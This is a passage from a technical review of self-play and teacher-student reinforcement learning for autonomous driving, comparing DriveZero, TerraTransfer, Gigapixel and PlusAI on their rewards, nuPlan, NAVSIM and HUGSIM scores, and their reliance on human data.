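Demonstrations can come from a program instead of a person. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, used a simple rule-based controller to demonstrate a manoeuvre that a learner is unlikely to discover.

In the motorway scene, two slow vehicles box in the car. To get past, it must first slow down and change lanes through the gap behind one of them. This lowers its reward at first, but escaping eventually earns much more, because the speed part of the reward rises from 0.13 at 10 m/s to 1 at 15 m/s. However, the discount factor is 0.8 and the car makes two decisions a second, so a reward five seconds away counts only 11% as much as an immediate one. In the tests, plain SAC always stayed behind the slow vehicles.

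The controller drove 200 demonstration episodes. At first, 60% of the learner's training samples came from these, and the share fell to zero over 1,000 episodes. Each demonstrated action also earned a 2-point bonus. A KL penalty, which weakened during training, kept the learner close to a randomised version of the controller that chose the prescribed action 90% of the time and otherwise picked one of the other eight.

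| Method | Escaped | Collisions | Average speed (m/s) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0% | 0% | 10.5 | 21.3 |
| KL penalty only | 0% | 0% | 10.9 | 26.8 |
| Demonstrations only | 100% | 5% | 12.1 | 36.7 |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 12.6 | 44.9 |
| Rule-based controller | 100% | 0% | 11.5 | 24.7 |

The final policy drove faster than its teacher and earned considerably more reward. It could surpass the teacher because the teacher's influence faded, whereas Roach's reward tied its policy to a rule-based target speed throughout training. The penalty alone did not help the car escape, so the learner seems to have needed examples of the whole manoeuvre, including the reward at the end.

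Demonstrations from a rule-based controller are easy to produce only when somebody can write rules that work. The rules here were simple because the test had no vehicles approaching from behind, and the team set the controller's "safe to overtake" signal by hand. Training and testing also used the same scene and settings. The experiment shows that a mediocre controller can help a learner get past an obstacle, but it gives little evidence about traffic the controller was not designed for. The demonstrations also reflect the designer's idea of good driving, so they can't replace recordings of human drivers if the aim is to learn human conventions.

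### The human data and expert knowledge that remain

The methods differ less in whether they use human data than in where they use it.

| Method | Demonstrations | Other recorded data in training |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 40 human drives per manoeuvre or style | None |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 30 minutes of human driving | Maps, starts and goals from up to 50,000 scenes |
| *SPACeR* | Waymo's training set, through the reference model | 10,000 scenes, with replayed pedestrians and cyclists in the main runs |
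| Wang and colleagues | Recordings from the first city | None from the new city |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 drives by a rule-based controller | None |

The 30-minute method uses expert knowledge at five of the seven entry points. The policy receives exact positions and lanes. People limited its acceleration and steering to a realistic range, partly based on recorded driving. They also wrote a reward with three terms, supplied the demonstrations, and took the training world from recorded scenes. The policy starts from random weights and has no run-time checks. Compared with Gigaflow, the method adds demonstrations but needs far fewer decisions about the reward. NOMAD also relies on a sixth entry point, the starting policy.

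## From simulator state to cameras and real roads: DriveZero

CaRL and Gigaflow learned from exact positions, speeds and lanes, which a car on a real road must estimate from its sensors. *DriveZero*, a technical report Xiaomi EV published in September 2026, addresses this in two stages. First, a teacher learns to drive by trial and error from exact data. Then a student that receives only camera images learns to copy the teacher.

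### Why trial and error from camera images is expensive

Networks that process images are large. Xiaomi's student has 338 million parameters, while the teacher has 5.7 million. The teacher trained for about 52 billion steps in 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. Assuming it saw each scene once per pass through the data, the student trained on about 8.4 million examples in 38 hours on 16 processors. At that speed, training on 52 billion examples would take the 16 processors about 27 years.

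A reinforcement learner also needs a new image at every step, because the camera view depends on what the car has just done. Realistic images take a long time to compute. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (June 2026) therefore presents Gigapixel, a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes and traffic lights as small spheres. It produces images about 1,000 times as fast as HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs realistic scenes from recorded camera images.

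Even with these simple images, reinforcement learning was much slower than copying a teacher. The team trained a small image network both ways, and copying reached a driving score of 60 out of 100 in about one three-thousandth of the steps. A likely reason is that a reward is a single number that may arrive seconds after the action that earned it, while a teacher shows the student what to do at every step.

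The two-stage approach is older than these systems. Roach, the CARLA planner whose reward uses a rule-based driver, was also the teacher for a single-camera policy.

### A teacher trained in 922,703 recorded scenes

Xiaomi's teacher, DriveRL, starts from random weights and learns with PPO. Each training world starts from one of 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes and runs for up to 110 steps, or 22 seconds. The surrounding vehicles replay the recording in half of the worlds and follow IDM in the other half. The teacher gets about 330 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow.

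Recordings contain few emergency stops, so the simulator adds some. It marks 3% of the vehicles ahead of the car, and each marked vehicle has a 5% chance of braking hard at each step. Over a full run of 110 steps, the chance that a marked vehicle brakes hard at least once is 1 − 0.95¹¹⁰, or more than 99%.

Road users who appear only later in a recording are harder to handle, because a new vehicle might appear on top of the learner's car if the learner has driven further than the human did. The simulator therefore adds new road users only while the car is within 5 m of the human driver's position at that moment and faces nearly the same way. At 10 m/s, a learner one second ahead of the human is 10 m away, so no new road users appear. As a result, the learner meets more traffic if it drives roughly like the human.

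### One point for good driving and half a point for the goal

The reward at each step is

r = h + (1 − d)(g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆/110).

Here h is the penalty for a serious event. It is −1 for a collision, while the penalty for leaving the road has a base value of −2 and changes with the car's speed. Either event ends the run and sets d to 1. The bonus g is 0.5 when the car first comes within 1.5 m of its goal. The six scores q lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the car stays out of other lanes, keeps to the lane centre, avoids the kerb, drives comfortably, keeps a safe time to collision and obeys the speed limit.

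A perfect step earns 1/110, or about 0.009 points. If harsh braking lowers the comfort score to 0.5, the step earns half as much. If the car also drifts far enough from the lane centre to lower its lane-centre score to 0.5, the step earns a quarter as much. As in CaRL's reward, multiplying the scores prevents the learner from making up for bad driving in one respect with good driving in another.

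None of the six scores rewards progress. A car that is stationary and well positioned in its lane could apparently collect almost the full point over a run, so the goal bonus is the main incentive to drive. At the start of each run, the simulator picks one or two of the human driver's later positions as goals, favouring the latest ones, and moves half of the goals to a nearby lane centre.

These goals reflect some of the human's decisions, although they don't reveal the human's path or speed. For example, if the human spent the rest of the recording waiting at a red light, the goal lies in front of the stop line, and the learner has no reason to go further. In tests, the teacher instead gets two points on the planned route, about 6 and 12 seconds ahead at its current speed.

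The reward has no penalty for running a red light. In a separate experiment, the team added one, and the share of scenes in which the policy ran a red light that the human had obeyed fell from 3.88% to 2.03%. Scores on all six nuPlan tests also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. nuPlan gives no credit for stopping at red lights, and stopping probably reduces progress. The published scores come from a teacher trained without the penalty, so, like CaRL's, they are not evidence that the policy stops at red lights.

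### Comparing 64 actions before choosing one

The trained teacher can either carry out its preferred action straight away or first compare it with alternatives. For the comparison, it draws 63 other actions from its own policy and simulates one second of driving, or five steps, after each of the 64. It then scores each action by

S = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + γ⁴r₄ + γ⁵V,

where γ is 0.99 and V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come after that second. If a simulated collision ends the second early, the later terms drop out.

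The car switches from its preferred action to an alternative only if the alternative scores at least 0.03 points higher, because smaller differences may be prediction errors. For example, if the preferred action scores 0.80, the car switches if the best alternative scores 0.84 but not if it scores 0.82.

This search uses the hand-written reward at run time, but it is not a shield, because the car still carries out one of the 64 actions even if all of them lead to a collision. The simulation also assumes that other vehicles keep turning and accelerating as they are now, so it cannot predict that one is about to brake.

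The table gives nuPlan scores, with non-reactive traffic first and reactive traffic second.

| Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard | Test14-random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.2 / 94.3 | 90.0 / 89.2 | 94.5 / 95.0 |
| Teacher with search | 95.5 / 94.5 | 91.1 / 89.2 | 95.9 / 95.1 |
| Replay of the human drive | 93.5 / 80.3 | 86.0 / 68.8 | 94.0 / 75.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 / 92.1 | 65.1 / 75.2 | 90.1 / 91.6 |

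With 64 candidates, the search raises the teacher's mean over the six tests from 93.01 to 93.57. With eight candidates, the gain is 0.11 points.

The Xiaomi team emphasises that the teacher beats the human replay in every test. Most of its lead is in reactive traffic, where the replay is at a disadvantage. In non-reactive traffic, which is a fairer comparison, the teacher leads by 0.5 to 4.0 points.

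On Val14 with reactive traffic, the teacher scores only about half a point higher than Gigaflow overall and 0.2 points higher for avoiding at-fault collisions. Unlike Gigaflow, the teacher trained on nuPlan scenes and with an approximation of the IDM traffic used in the test.

### A student with four cameras

The student receives images from four cameras, the car's motion and a navigation command such as "left". It proposes 64 paths for the next four seconds. A second part of the network, the scoring head, estimates how good each path is, and the student picks the one with the highest estimate.

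Several paths are useful because there is often more than one good way to drive. Suppose the teacher passes a parked van on the left in one scene and waits behind it in a similar one. A student with a single path might learn the average of the two and clip the van. Here, training compares all 64 paths with the teacher's and corrects only the closest one, so one path can learn to pass the van and another to wait.

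The student's image network learned to reproduce the internal outputs of four existing vision models with different strengths, such as outlines or distances. It trained on ordinary photographs and driving images, and the team did not have to label cars or lanes for this stage. In a comparison using small networks, the student scored half a point higher on the NAVSIM benchmark with this method than with DINOv3, the best single model.

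However, the student learns from camera images of recorded drives, paired with the path the teacher would take, and never drives during training. This brings back distribution shift, because the images show only places where a human driver put the car. DriveZero partly compensates by adding 237,000 simulated scenes from outside ordinary driving to the 100,000 recorded ones. On a harder version of NAVSIM, this lowered the student's score from 84.1 to 82.3 for recorded positions but raised it from 60.8 to 69.1 for positions shifted away from the recording.

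### What it takes to beat the human driver on NAVSIM

NAVSIM tests a planner on one moment from a recorded drive. The planner outputs a four-second path, which it cannot correct on the way, and NAVSIM calculates what would happen if the car followed it. The table shows the main parts of the score, each out of 100.

| Driver | No collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
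| Human driver | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| Student | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| Student with added simulation data | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

The student equals the human's total score of 94.8 and reaches 95.3 with the added simulation data, but this does not mean that it drives more safely than a person. The human is better on all three safety measures, and almost all the points the human loses are for making too little progress. The student has more collisions and road departures but makes up for them in the score by getting further in four seconds. The Xiaomi team shows scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road looks clear. The human may sometimes have just been slow, but a driver can also have reasons to wait that the scoring formula does not include.

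The student does much worse when it has to drive continuously. In HUGSIM, where each action changes what the cameras see next, the student with the added data completed an average of 54.5% of its route. Its overall score was 46.6 out of 100, well above the best earlier result in the comparison, 38.5. These scenes include drivers who try to cause collisions, so the student would fail less often in ordinary traffic than these figures suggest. Even so, they show that a score of 95 for four-second paths is weak evidence that the student can complete a whole trip.

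### Testing the claim of no human demonstrations

The system learned without human demonstrations only in the narrow sense that neither the teacher nor the student was trained to reproduce a human's path. Recorded drives still supplied the student's camera images and the teacher's scenes and goals.

The team trained three versions of a smaller student and tested them on NAVSIM to find out whether the teacher's paths are better training data than human ones.

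| Paths that the student copied | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Human driver's | 93.92 |
| Teacher's | 93.61 |
| Teacher's, with varied goals | 94.41 |

With the same goals, the teacher's paths were slightly worse than the human's, and they became better only when the team varied the goals. For example, where the human drove straight on, the team could give the student the command "left" and have the teacher demonstrate a left turn. A recording shows only what the human did, so the teacher's advantage is that it can demonstrate more manoeuvres from each scene. However, all three scores lie within one point of each other, and the team does not report how much they vary between training runs.

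All three students also had the same scoring head, which learned to predict hand-written metrics for collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision, comfort and driving direction. NAVSIM calculates its score from these same metrics, so the students were trained on the test's formula, which the human drivers in the recordings were not trying to satisfy.

### TerraTransfer and Gigapixel

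*TerraTransfer* and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* both combine a self-play teacher with a camera-based student, but they remove different kinds of knowledge.

The teacher in *TerraTransfer* needs no recorded drives. A program places vehicles on nuPlan's road maps and picks goals 20 to 100 m further along the lanes. The teacher trained for 2.4 billion km in four days on 16 GPUs. The student keeps the part of the teacher that chooses actions and replaces only the parts that process roads and vehicles.

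Training this replacement requires camera images paired with the exact state of the scene, because the teacher needs that state to choose an action. The student learned from 1.83 million such pairs, about 51 hours of nuPlan recordings. Training used two losses. One compares the two policies' action probabilities, and the other compares how they group scenes, so that the student treats two scenes as similar when the teacher does. The student scored 0.490 on HUGSIM with both losses and 0.31 to 0.32 with either one alone.

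The team also tested whether the student benefits from the skill of the drivers in the recordings. They replaced the recorded images with the same number of images from a simulated car that chose its actions at random, and the student still scored 0.445. This supports the claim that the student does not need skilled demonstrations. However, the random drives were in HUGSIM, the simulator also used for the test, so the student may have benefited from training on images similar to those in the test.

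The teacher scored 0.520 with exact positions, so switching to cameras lowered the score by only 0.03. But even the teacher completed just 58% of its route on average. *TerraTransfer* changed parts of the HUGSIM formula and used 88 scenarios, so these scores are not comparable with Xiaomi's 46.6. The system cannot recognise brake lights or hand signals, and its simulator only partly supports junctions with traffic lights. The main text includes a reward for obeying traffic rules, but the detailed reward list has no red-light penalty.

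The Gigapixel system deals with distribution shift more directly, because its student drives during training. In its training method, DAgger, the student acts and the teacher shows what it would have done in the same situations. The student controls every vehicle in the scene, so it also has to cope with the errors of its own copies. From each situation, the teacher drives on for four seconds in a copy of the simulator, and the student learns from that path. If the student drifts towards the kerb, for example, the teacher demonstrates the way back.

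The student then learns to interpret real images instead of boxes. DriveZero draws a box version of each recorded scene and trains the image network to produce the same internal output for the real image as for the box version. The part that plans the path stays unchanged. This training needed at most about 100,000 image pairs.

Among simple students, which propose one path each, those that practised driving during training scored higher on HUGSIM. A student that never drove during training scored 18.6, one that practised with a single car scored 30.1, and one that practised in self-play scored 33.2. But Xiaomi's student, which never drove either, scored 39.4 without the added simulation data, slightly more than the 38.5 of the best Gigapixel student. Evidently a student can score well without practice, though Xiaomi's also has a larger image network and differs in many other ways.

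The Gigapixel student drove more cautiously than an imitation learner with the same design. Its average collision speed was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitation learner. The imitation learner scored higher in the most extreme scenarios, apparently because it sometimes outran the cars that were trying to hit it.

The Gigapixel teacher relies more on recordings than the *TerraTransfer* teacher does. Its goals are the final positions of recorded drivers, its navigation commands come from their paths, and its speed limits are their top speeds plus a margin.

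| | *DriveZero* | *TerraTransfer* | *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's goals | Recorded human positions | Generated from the map | Recorded human positions |
| Vehicles around the teacher | Recordings and IDM | Copies of the teacher | Mostly copies of the teacher |
| Student drives during training | No | No | Yes, in a world of boxes |
| Labelled camera recordings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
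| Hand-written metrics choose the path | Yes, through the scoring head | No | Yes, in the better version |

On the harder NAVSIM test, the scoring head mattered more than the source of the paths. The Gigapixel student scored 29.5 with a single path and 50.1 with 64 paths and a scoring head. Imitation learners with the same two designs scored 25.5 and 48.3. Replacing human paths with self-play gained about 2 to 4 points, while adding more paths and a scorer based on hand-written metrics gained over 20.

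### A small fleet and a demonstration video

*DriveZero* states that Xiaomi's team also deployed the policy on "a small fleet of vehicles" and demonstrated it in real traffic on a crowded urban road, with a video on the project page. These cars ran DriveRL, the teacher, not the camera-only student. Other software detected road users, built a map as the car drove and supplied the goal points.

For driving on real roads, the team trained DriveRL on Xiaomi's own driving logs and let copies of the policy control some of the other vehicles. The observations came from automatically labelled recordings, mixed with the less accurate output of the cars' own detection software. The policy could therefore adapt to errors such as missing or misplaced vehicles before it had to rely on that software in traffic.

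Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of cars, the distance they drove or the number of interventions. Neither mentions a safety driver or a fallback system. The deployment shows that a policy trained from random weights can control a real car in dense traffic, but it gives no basis for estimating how often the car would crash.

### PlusAI's check on learned plans

PlusAI develops software for self-driving lorries. According to *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, a page on the company's website, the learned planner in its SuperDrive system proposes several paths. A safety layer called Guardrails then screens them with collision checks and "other fundamental constraints" before the lorry follows one. The company adds that even the smartest learning system "isn't a safety case on its own".

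The scoring head in Xiaomi's student also accounts for collisions, but it is a neural network that estimates the risk from images. Guardrails is more like a shield because, as the company describes it, it can reject a path that the learned planner has chosen.

PlusAI does not state what the other constraints are, what happens if every path fails, or how often Guardrails rejects a path. It also claims that its system's safety is "moving beyond human capability", but gives no crash figures. The company's statements about its own product are weak evidence of how safe the lorries are, but better evidence of how it divides the work between learning and rules.

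PlusAI also still uses human data. SuperDrive builds on more than 7 million miles of expert driving, and self-play adds situations that are rare on the road. For instance, the developers can instruct 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same time.

### The expert knowledge DriveZero still needs

Xiaomi's system uses expert knowledge at five of the seven entry points. The teacher receives exact positions and lanes, and on the road it depends on separate detection and mapping software. People set the limits on steering and acceleration and chose the vehicle model. They also wrote the reward and the metrics for the scoring head. At run time, the search and the scoring head use this knowledge to choose between actions or paths, but they do not block dangerous ones. The scenes and goals in the training world come from human driving.

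The teacher's policy starts with no driving knowledge, and the student's image network starts with knowledge of images but not of how to drive. The student copies demonstrations only from the teacher.
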